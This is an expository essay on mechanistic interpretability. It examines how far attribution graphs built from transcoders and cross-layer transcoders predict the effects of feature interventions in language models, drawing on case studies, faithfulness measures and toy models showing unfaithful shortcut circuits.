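The library can also keep a change in place while the model writes a longer text. Gemma-2 2B normally continues the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout, it continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The continuation was still about basketball, as we'd expect if the model handles language and sport separately. But one sampled continuation is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which steps connect the Spanish features to the choice of words.

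### Why attention stays fixed

During an intervention, Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns at their values from the unaltered run, as they do when computing the graph's edges. If the patterns could change, the result would mix the effect the graph predicts with effects it doesn't represent, and a mismatch between prediction and result would be hard to interpret.

Like the graph, a test with frozen attention can't show how features affect where heads attend. Suppose a feature's main role is to make a head attend to the word "Dallas". If we suppress the feature with attention frozen, the head still attends to "Dallas", and the feature seems hardly to matter. A successful test with frozen attention therefore supports a claim about what the model does with information after the heads have moved it, but doesn't explain why they moved it.

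### Which part of a chain the test can refute

Freezing attention also affects how much weight we should give a confirmed prediction. Take a chain in which feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes the token X. If we suppress A, B will almost certainly become weaker whatever the model's mechanism is, so this result is little evidence for the edge from A to B.

Suppose A contributes +1.5 to B's preactivation of 2.0. Reversing A turns the +1.5 into −1.5, so B's preactivation should fall by 3, to −1.0, and B should switch off. This calculation uses A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and the frozen attention weights, all of which were already used to compute the edge weight. The intervention adds exactly this change in A's output to the residual stream, so when we measure B by applying its encoder there, we are mostly repeating the multiplication that gave us the edge.

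Ameisen and colleagues say the agreement is guaranteed if the clamped range extends to B's layer. If the range ends earlier, the agreement is only nearly guaranteed, because the MLPs in between can respond and may disturb the result.

The effects after B are the informative part of the test. If the transcoder is right, the MLP at B's layer should now stop writing what B used to write. The real MLP may not, for example because it was responding to another signal that usually occurs with B. Its output would then hardly change, and C would stay active. If C and then X weaken, the model's own MLPs have responded as the graph predicted, without the set-up forcing them to.

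Even then, if A also has a direct edge to C, some of the drop in C is as automatic as the drop in B. The drop in C supports the path through B only if it is larger than the direct edge alone would produce. A researcher who sees every later supernode drop therefore needs to know which of them have a direct edge from A.

Single strong edges tend to pass intervention tests even when the way their weights are calculated doesn't guarantee it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on the strongest edges of graphs whose weights are only approximations. The effects had the predicted sign in about 100% of cases.

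Lindsey and colleagues name two ways effects after the clamped range can differ from what the graph predicts. A direct effect may be real but too weak to overcome other mechanisms that the graph missed. Or an indirect effect through several features may not exist in the underlying model. They regard the model's output as the most important check because it is easy to interpret and free of these complications. But many features have a direct edge to a logit, and that part of the change in the output is as predictable as the change in B.

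### The acronym

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths to "DAG" in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" by reversing one supernode at a time in the 18-layer model, using $M = -1$. They reported the range of layers where this suppressed the output most.

Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. This result was nearly certain, because the step from a word to its initial is a direct edge that runs through attention heads. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, which promote an acronym beginning with those two letters. This effect is more interesting because, insofar as it passes through the features for the initials, it depends on how the model's MLPs respond.

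In the graph, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through groups of features in layer 13 and later. If the model works the same way, extending the clamped range towards layer 13 should make the effect level off, and extending it further should reduce the effect, because the later groups can no longer respond. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the observed decrease to this clamping. This check is useful because an effect that reached the output directly would not depend on the later MLPs responding.

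Reversing "say _A", which promotes an A in second place, had only a minor effect on the output at the standard strength. The researchers saw a clear effect only at $M = -5$. They explain this partly by the size of the groups, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. "Say _A" also acts on the output only indirectly, through "say DA_". This explanation is plausible, but it means that the researchers did not count a weak result at the standard strength against the path.

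The intervention held the heads' attention patterns fixed, so it could not test how the model matches words to positions in the acronym, which requires the heads to fetch the D from "Digital" and the A from "Analytics". It also could not test the researchers' suspicion that "National" matters mainly through attention.

### Michael Jordan and basketball

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph contains two main paths, one of which starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports alike. The other starts at the name and runs through basketball features, which promote "basketball" and inhibit "football".

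If the two paths are separate, suppressing the start of one should reduce the logit of "basketball" without much effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the logit and a comparatively small one on the other supernode. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball, halfway along the "Michael Jordan" path, also had a large effect on the logit.

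The small effects are good evidence that the graph's main paths also run in parallel in the underlying model. The model could have connected them through something the transcoder missed, and the intervention could have revealed such a connection. With attention frozen, however, it could have revealed only a connection that ran through the MLPs or through what the heads copy.

The large effects on the logit are harder to interpret. Both the "Michael Jordan" and the "sport" supernodes also have direct edges to "basketball", through attention heads alone, so some of the drop in the logit comes through those edges. The results show that the name and the basketball features both matter, but not how much of the name's effect passes through those features.

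The intervention also doesn't explain the start of the path, where the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person. Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to do this. Their supernode groups features for the name "Michael", an early feature for the two words together, features for other celebrities, and features that also respond to unrelated concepts. They suppressed all of these at once, so the result doesn't show which features contributed to the effect and which merely happened to be active.

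### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph has separate paths for the last digit of the answer and its approximate size. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" (_6) and "ends in 9" (_9) lead to a feature for that combination (_6 + _9), which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. On the approximate path, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to features for a sum of about 92. The two paths meet in features for a sum ending in 95, which promote the answer.

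There is a mathematical reason to expect a middle step such as _6 + _9. A feature's preactivation adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Suppose a single feature were to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. With $p$ for the preactivation,

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left lie above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must as well. So the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum. The argument applies to the neurons of the underlying model as well as to the CLT's features, so here the graph is not our only reason to believe in that step.

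The researchers reversed each supernode in turn and measured all the later ones. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the features for a sum ending in 5 and for a sum ending in 95, but left the approximate path mostly intact. Suppressing "about 30" or "about 59" weakened the approximate path without affecting the last-digit path. These effects extend several steps beyond the altered features, well past the one step where an effect is guaranteed.

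A simple explanation of Haiku's answers fits one suppression experiment but not the other. With the _6 features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate path could still have supplied the 9 in the tens place, while the model, left with only a 9 for the last digits, added 9 to itself and got 18, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the _9 features should make the model add 6 to itself, get 12, and answer 92, but Haiku answered 91.

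The graph predicted only that the last digit would be wrong and that the answer would stay about the right size. Both 98 and 92 fit that prediction, since both are in the nineties. The idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself came from the first result, and it failed on the second. Ameisen and colleagues comment that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt". If they had tried only _6, the explanation would have looked convincing. Reversing a feature also puts the model into a state that it may never reach on an ordinary prompt, so the particular wrong digit may reflect the intervention more than the way Haiku adds.

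The researchers also reversed features further along. Suppressing _6 + _9 spread Haiku's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread them over a wider band. They suggest that the wider band may come from the features for a sum of about 92, which were still active, but they did not test this separately. The results fit a model that combines a precise last digit with a rough total. Attention heads carry the digits of both numbers to the equals sign, where Haiku combines them, so the interventions did not address how the digits get there.

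## How well do graphs predict the effects of interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues chose the acronym, Michael Jordan and 36 + 59 prompts as case studies. Graphs might predict the effects of interventions well on such prompts but badly on ordinary ones, or well for the few paths a researcher labels but badly for the rest. So the researchers also ran checks in which they altered every feature, whether or not they could explain what it did.

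### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

In one experiment, researchers ablated features one at a time on a sample of 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They then compared how well three numbers predicted this change: the feature's activation, its direct edges to the output, and its influence score, which also counts paths through other features. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edges and then activation.

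This comparison favored direct edges, because an ablation with frozen attention is almost guaranteed to confirm them. Influence still predicted the effects of ablation better, which is evidence that the longer paths in the graph correspond to something in the underlying model.

A companion experiment tested pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured the change in the features downstream of it, as a fraction of their original activation. Influence would be a poor guide to these effects if previously inactive parts of the model often compensated for the missing feature. Averaged over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, where 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In the three examples the researchers plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect,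 or low influence and a large effect.

### What a correlation of 0.72 leaves open

Influence has no sign, so the researchers dropped the sign of each measured effect. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, not their size. Suppose a feature has influence scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on three others, and ablating it changes them by −1%, +2% and −3%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but nobody could have predicted from the scores which feature would rise or that the largest change would be 3%.

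The ablation also removed only part of what each feature does. For example, for a feature in layer 5, the researchers removed what it writes to layers 5, 6 and 7, a range they call arbitrary. But the feature's influence score also counts what it writes to all later layers. We don't know whether a longer range would have given a higher or lower correlation. The correlation also doesn't cover effects on attention, which stayed fixed.

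The most important limitation is that the 0.72 figure includes pairs with a strong direct edge, for which agreement is nearly automatic. A figure for pairs connected only through other features would better test whether multi-step paths are real, and it would probably be lower.

### Perturbing the whole replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change to it and to the underlying model at one token position, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the two residual streams changed at each later layer. They tried adding random directions, adding a feature's encoder vector, and altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last the most realistic, because a random direction may barely affect the model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

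One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two movements was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares directions only, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The error also depends on size. If the predicted movement is $r$ times as large as the true one, $c$ is the cosine similarity, and we divide the squared error by the squared size of the true movement, then

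$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this gives 0.4. The two reported averages are therefore consistent with a prediction of the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the correct direction. A prediction at the same angle but 60% of the right size would give the same error. Predicting no movement at all would give an error of 1, so one layer later the replacement model does much better than that baseline but is still noticeably inaccurate.

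The errors compound further on. The predicted direction gets worse gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on magnitude as potentially catastrophic. If the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.6 and the predicted movement is three times too large, the formula gives an error of 6.4, which is worse than predicting no movement. They suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this. In the underlying model, a vector that grows is divided by a larger number, which limits the growth, whereas the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

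Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLPs' outputs more accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of interventions' effects, and their predictions of magnitude worsened more. Training a bigger CLT therefore may not make the graph a better guide to interventions.

PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities to the CLT's. Their normalised error was lower than the CLT's one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs the errors then accumulated slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths, because each step through another feature can add error. On this evidence neither type is clearly more faithful, since PLTs have a small advantage close to the change and CLTs have one further away.

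The paper acknowledges that these results seem at odds with the successful case studies. This may be partly because the case studies test only the direction of an effect, so a prediction can pass even if it is badly wrong about the size.

### Keeping the circuit and removing everything else

All of these figures come from the team that developed the method. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of graph on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used the MLPs' own neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features, so their graphs have no reconstruction errors. They scored the neurons with RelP, which freezes attention and normalisation much as an attribution graph does, and also replaces each neuron's nonlinearity with a fixed multiplier. They ran the tests on the original model.

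The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the difference $m$ between the two logits measures how well it does. Arora and colleagues took the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit $C$ and set all other neurons to their average values over a dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, $\overline{C}$. With $M$ for the whole model and $\varnothing$ for the model with every neuron ablated, the two resulting measures are

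$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where each $m$ is an average over the test sentences. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 and the fully ablated model has no preference. If the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit prefers it by 0.4, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the job.

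About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four types of sentence. Circuits needed more neurons when they were chosen by integrated gradients, an older method that averages a neuron's gradient over several steps between two inputs. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features did about as well as neuron circuits of the same size. Arora and colleagues did not include transcoders in this comparison, so we can't infer from it how a standard attribution graph would score. But it is good evidence that a linear approximation made with frozen attention can pick out the components that matter, at least for a simple grammatical choice.

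A graph can include the right neurons but connect them wrongly, so the researchers tested the edges. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and kept only the strongest edges. Faithfulness was over 80% with about 100,000 edges. Scoring edges by direct effect worked better than scoring them by total effect through other neurons, which supports drawing only direct effects in an attribution graph.

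But 100,000 edges are too many for anyone to read. The box-and-arrow diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* have perhaps a dozen boxes, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether those diagrams suffice to produce the output. The diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". So a high faithfulness score for a full circuit doesn't show that the simplified diagram a researcher extracts from it is also faithful.

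Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. From 257 high-scoring neurons they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups much like those in the Haiku graph. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons produced capitals of other states, as the two-step explanation predicts. They picked a steering strength between −4 and 4 for each group, so this result is mostly evidence about the direction of the effects rather than their size. Still, they found nearly the same structure and effects using a different model and different units.

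### Groups that nobody picked by hand

A researcher who selects 23 neurons out of 257 may select the ones that will work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed that choice by automating the whole process. Its software groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and affect the same outputs, and a language model then labels each group.

In an experiment on the Dallas question, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the neurons were divided into 64 groups and each group was set to zero in turn. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%, and removing most of the groups hardly changed its top answers. A few groups had large effects that fitted their labels. Removing the group labelled "capital city first token" led the model to answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Removing a group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7%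 and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group that inhibits southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

The many small effects are hard to interpret. Other groups may compensate for the ablated one by performing the same function, or the attribution may have exaggerated its importance. Ablating one group at a time can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Arora and colleagues ran a harder test with a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give harmful medical advice. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt, which produce such advice at very different rates, and correlated each group's attribution with those rates. Then, on the original prompt, they set a group's activations to zero or doubled them, and had another model judge 50 answers for each setting. With no intervention, 28% of answers were harmful.

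| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers, group at zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

If a group with a negative correlation suppresses harmful advice, removing it should raise the rate of harmful advice above 28%, and doubling it should lower the rate below 28%. That happened for "pills safety redirect", and the reverse happened for "ridiculous-to-introductory", as expected from its positive correlation. The other three groups did not behave as predicted. Judging by both its correlation and its label, removing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but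 it eliminated harmful advice. Arora and colleagues think "urgent medication reminders" controls the model's broader tendency to follow instructions.

Steering worked only for the two groups with the strongest correlations, but five groups are too few to tell how strong a correlation has to be for steering to work. Steering also made some answers incoherent, up to 21% of them when "pills safety redirect" was set to zero. I would not expect a group's label and correlation to reliably predict the sign of its effect, so the sign still has to be tested by steering the group.

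### Blind tests in an image model

*DifFRACT* tested graphs of FLUX.1 schnell, an open image generator. For ten of the experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them, a safeguard that most language-model studies lack. During an intervention, the rest of the model ran as usual, including 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

One graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Other features represent the dog itself, so the graph predicted that reversing this feature alone would not turn a dog into a cat, and it did not in any of 36 images. Suppressing only the dog features produced a cat in one of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, but the joint intervention also used different strengths, which may account for some of the difference.

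Another experiment compared the graph with ways of choosing features that need less computation. The model tends to generate a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. Over eight prompts with 30 images each, the model produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images when the three features were chosen from the graph. It did so in 76.7% when they were features often active at the same time as the "red" feature, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was 56.2% when only the "red" feature was suppressed, and 36.2% for the unaltered model.

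The graph's advantage was fewer side effects. The companion features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the features chosen by co-activation. However, on a prompt for a blue strawberry, the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in all 30 images. Without a comparison at an equal number of features, the increase from 36.2% to 82.1% would have made the graph look much more successful than it was.

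### High influence is not enough

Baselines matter because meaningless features can score well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Birardi and Paulo included both a random baseline and one based on influence in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026). They automatically grouped the CLT features of Gemma-2 2B by their responses to a few related prompts. Then they tried to make the model name the capital of a different state by suppressing the features for the original city, state or capital and amplifying those for the new one. They let attention change during the intervention, so a success could not come from freezing the attention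 patterns.

The labelled groups of features redirected the answer in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between US states. Random features, matched for number and layer, redirected it in 0.7%, and the most influential features, matched for total influence, in 4.2%. Many of the most influential features probably help with any question about a state capital, so altering them disrupts the answer without steering it towards a particular city. Influence helps us find features that matter, but we also need to know what they represent to predict the model's new answer.

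The 72.8% success rate is a best case because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and counted a success if any of them worked. If the default amplification of 20 failed, they also searched for a better one. They gave the baselines a similar search over strengths, so the large gap between the baselines and the 72.8% is convincing. But a researcher who had to choose the groups and strength in advance would succeed less often.

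### Sign, rank, size and depth

The evidence is strongest that graphs can rank interventions by the size of their effects. Influence is better than simpler scores at predicting which ablations will change the output, and it ranks the effects between features fairly well. Ranking accuracy is the most useful kind for someone deciding which of several hundred features to test first.

The sign of a strong direct edge reliably predicts the direction of an intervention's effect, partly because the test nearly guarantees a match. Over longer paths, the predicted direction was usually right in the case studies, where researchers chose the groups of features carefully. The medical-advice experiment suggests that this may not hold for groups that software has formed and labelled.

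The evidence that graphs predict the size of an intervention's effect is poor, and the strengths that researchers use also give reason for doubt. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero doesn't change the output enough. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often make it much stronger than it normally gets. *DifFRACT* used multiples from −15 to −80. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But large multiples would also be necessary if a feature mattered less than the graph suggests, and a successful result at a large multiple doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

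Ameisen and colleagues find that attribution graphs predict an intervention's effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. A correct prediction at the first step of a path is therefore weak evidence about the last step, so testing a path from the early layers to the output requires measurements at several points along it.

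## Can a graph match the model's output and still show the wrong mechanism?

A graph can reproduce a model's output at every layer and still show steps the model never took. This is very hard to demonstrate in a large language model because nobody knows its true steps. Researchers have therefore studied what transcoders learn from networks small enough that the exact mechanism is known.

### A feature for a repeated data point

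Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he calls very preliminary, used a single layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output number depends only on the input number in the same position. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these two terms for each number.

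He then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original layer does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers had also shifted so that they stayed off on this input.

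If $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature's activation on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the transcoder correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the original layer gives 0.9, 1 and 1. But the feature's activation falls to 0.9, so the transcoder gives 0.9 in all three places. A graph for $p$ would trace each of the three outputs back to all three inputs, although in the original layer each output depends on only one input.

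The sparsity penalty encourages the extra feature to form, because representing $p$ takes three active features without it and only one with it. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and how often $p$ was repeated, and found that their product determined whether such a feature formed.

Language models probably memorise some passages, and a feature for one of those passages correctly reflects what the model does. So when a graph contains a feature that responds to one specific text, the model may have memorised that text, or only the transcoder may have.

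### Matching the slopes

The transcoder gets the value right on $p$ but the slopes wrong. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians of the original layer and of the transcoder in the example are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

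$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Six entries here are off by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would take far too much computation in practice, but it's enough to multiply both by the same random vector and compare the results, because the squared difference between them is proportional to the full penalty on average. With the penalty added, the feature for $p$ disappeared, though the ordinary features for its three numbers remained slightly distorted.

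Olah doesn't claim this is the ideal solution. Training could lower the penalty without fixing the mechanism, by producing features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh in the sparsity penalty makes this less effective, because it penalizes weak activity more than a penalty on total activation would.

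A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the layer to respond strongly in one direction, for that concept, and weakly in nine others. The weak responses are a by-product of superposition, and a good transcoder should leave them out. The right target for Jacobian similarity is therefore somewhere below 1, but we don't know where, so it is hard to judge the seemingly low value of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured.

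Olah also argues that transcoders can't go arbitrarily wrong, because each one has to reproduce the true output of its MLP after a single nonlinear step. He compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for CLTs, because their features can write to later layers without reading what the layers in between produced.

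### Two steps turned into one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The inputs are +1 or −1, and the network has MLPs but no attention. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

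$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, $e = 1$ because $a$ is the larger of the first pair, $h = 1$ because $d$ is the larger of the second, and $f$ and $g$ are 0. The second layer gives $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the expression is true. If $c$ and $d$ had been equal, $h$ and $i$ would both have been 0. The answer depends on the intermediate results, and the network needs both layers to get it.

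The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. A PLT also reproduced them perfectly, but its second-layer features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

The CLT had learned a lookup table with eight working features. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true. The other four activate on inputs for which one of the XORs is false, and they correct the intermediate values.

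A simplified version of the feature for our input is

$$\text{JumpReLU}(a - b - c + d)$$

with a threshold of 3. The sum is 4 on this input and at most 2 on any other, so the feature is active only here. One of its decoders writes 1 to $e$ and to $h$ in the first layer, and another writes 1 to $i$ in the second. In the graph, the answer therefore comes straight from a first-layer feature, and $e$ and $h$ are side effects that play no part in it. All the error nodes are zero, so the replacement score would be a perfect 1.

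The usual intervention would not expose the mistake. If a researcher removes the feature's contribution from the first layer of the real network and lets the second layer respond, both $e$ and $h$ fall to 0, the second-layer neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, and the answer disappears, as the graph predicts. Clamping both layers gives the same result. The predicted effect appears even though the predicted route is wrong. This network is therefore an exception to Šekrst and Geld's reasonable argument that intervening on the original model keeps some independence from the substitute, because a wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that fail to appear.

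### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The standard sparsity penalty uses the length of all a CLT feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature has $N$ decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

So a feature that writes to nine layers has a length of 3, whereas nine separate features, one per layer, have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty widens the relative gap. If the activation times the constant $c$ is 1, the penalty is $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$ for the single feature and $9 \tanh(1) \approx 6.85$ for the nine features.

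On the XOR input above, the true mechanism needs three active features, for $e$, $h$ and $i$. The shortcut needs only one, which writes all three values. At the same activation, the sparsity penalty is $3 \tanh(1) \approx 2.28$ for the true mechanism and $\tanh(\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.94$ for the shortcut. Some CLTs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and switches off the rest. Extra decoders don't count toward that number.

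The penalty applies only to active features, so it can stay low even though a shallow shortcut usually needs many more features than the real mechanism. A lookup table, for example, can have a huge number of features with only one active at a time. The size of the dictionary is what limits such a shortcut. If the network had to check $k$ pairs instead of two, the true mechanism would need $2k + 1$ neurons, and the lookup table would need $2^k$ features for the inputs where the answer is true. With two pairs that is 5 neurons against 4 features, but with twenty pairs it is 41 neurons against about a million features.

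Lange and colleagues concede that in larger problems lookup tables may be infeasible and the CLT may have to learn the intermediate steps. But Olah's model suggests that a transcoder can still benefit from memorising only the frequent inputs and using the general mechanism for the rest.

### Early layers in real models

If training penalizes extra decoders only lightly, CLTs should put more of their active features in early layers, where a feature has the most later layers to write to. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers. They trained all the PLTs jointly on a summed loss, as one trains a CLT, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

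They also compared graphs of Gemma-2 2B made with an existing CLT and existing PLTs. The prompts included memorised text, hand-written prompts and random internet sentences. For each prompt, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely token, layer by layer. In the PLT graphs the total grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas in the CLT graphs nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

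Newer results on a larger model complicate this account. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. For each token they kept the 360 highest-scoring features across the whole model and let training determine how many fell in each layer. The number of active features peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, where the MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct, and was only 0.9 in the last layer. A CLT with the more common JumpReLU activation also peaked in layer 16.

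But the third layer had 13.8 active features even though it is easy to reconstruct, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute this surplus to the cheap decoders. The bias towards early layers therefore seems real, but it doesn't always put most active features in the first layer. The study measured where features are active, not how much each layer contributes to an output, so it doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result.

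Neither kind of concentration proves that a graph is wrong, because correctly collapsing a chain of repeated features also moves features to early layers. A feature that really persists from layer 1 to layer 10 can look the same in a graph as a shortcut that skips the computation in between. Lange and colleagues still describe their evidence from real models as preliminary in the abstract listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

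### The same prompt, two different stories

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the problem on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the PLT graph, a group of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another through several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the exchange also happens in the underlying model.

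They also see an advantage in the shorter graph. If a long chain of near-identical features is missing one because the PLT for that layer never learned it, a researcher can't trace the path any further back. A single CLT feature avoids that break. Collapsing the chain loses little for Copenhagen features that only carry the word forward, but it loses more for a Denmark feature, because Denmark is the answer to the analogy and where it first appears is part of the explanation.

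Lange and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. This prediction could rely on memorisation of the text alone or also on general knowledge of grammar.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". The graph also has earlier features for the "and/or" construction and for software licences, along with some direct connections from words of the licence that may reflect memorisation. On this reading, general grammar accounts for much of the prediction and memory adds a correction.

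The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature and one that is active at the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify single words or are active almost all the time. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. If this graph is right, the model simply looks up the next word.

Lange and colleagues then tested the verb-list features on text other than the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and in none of the controls. When they set the features to −0.7 times their original values, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they had made up, the same change shifted Gemma's predictions towards "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

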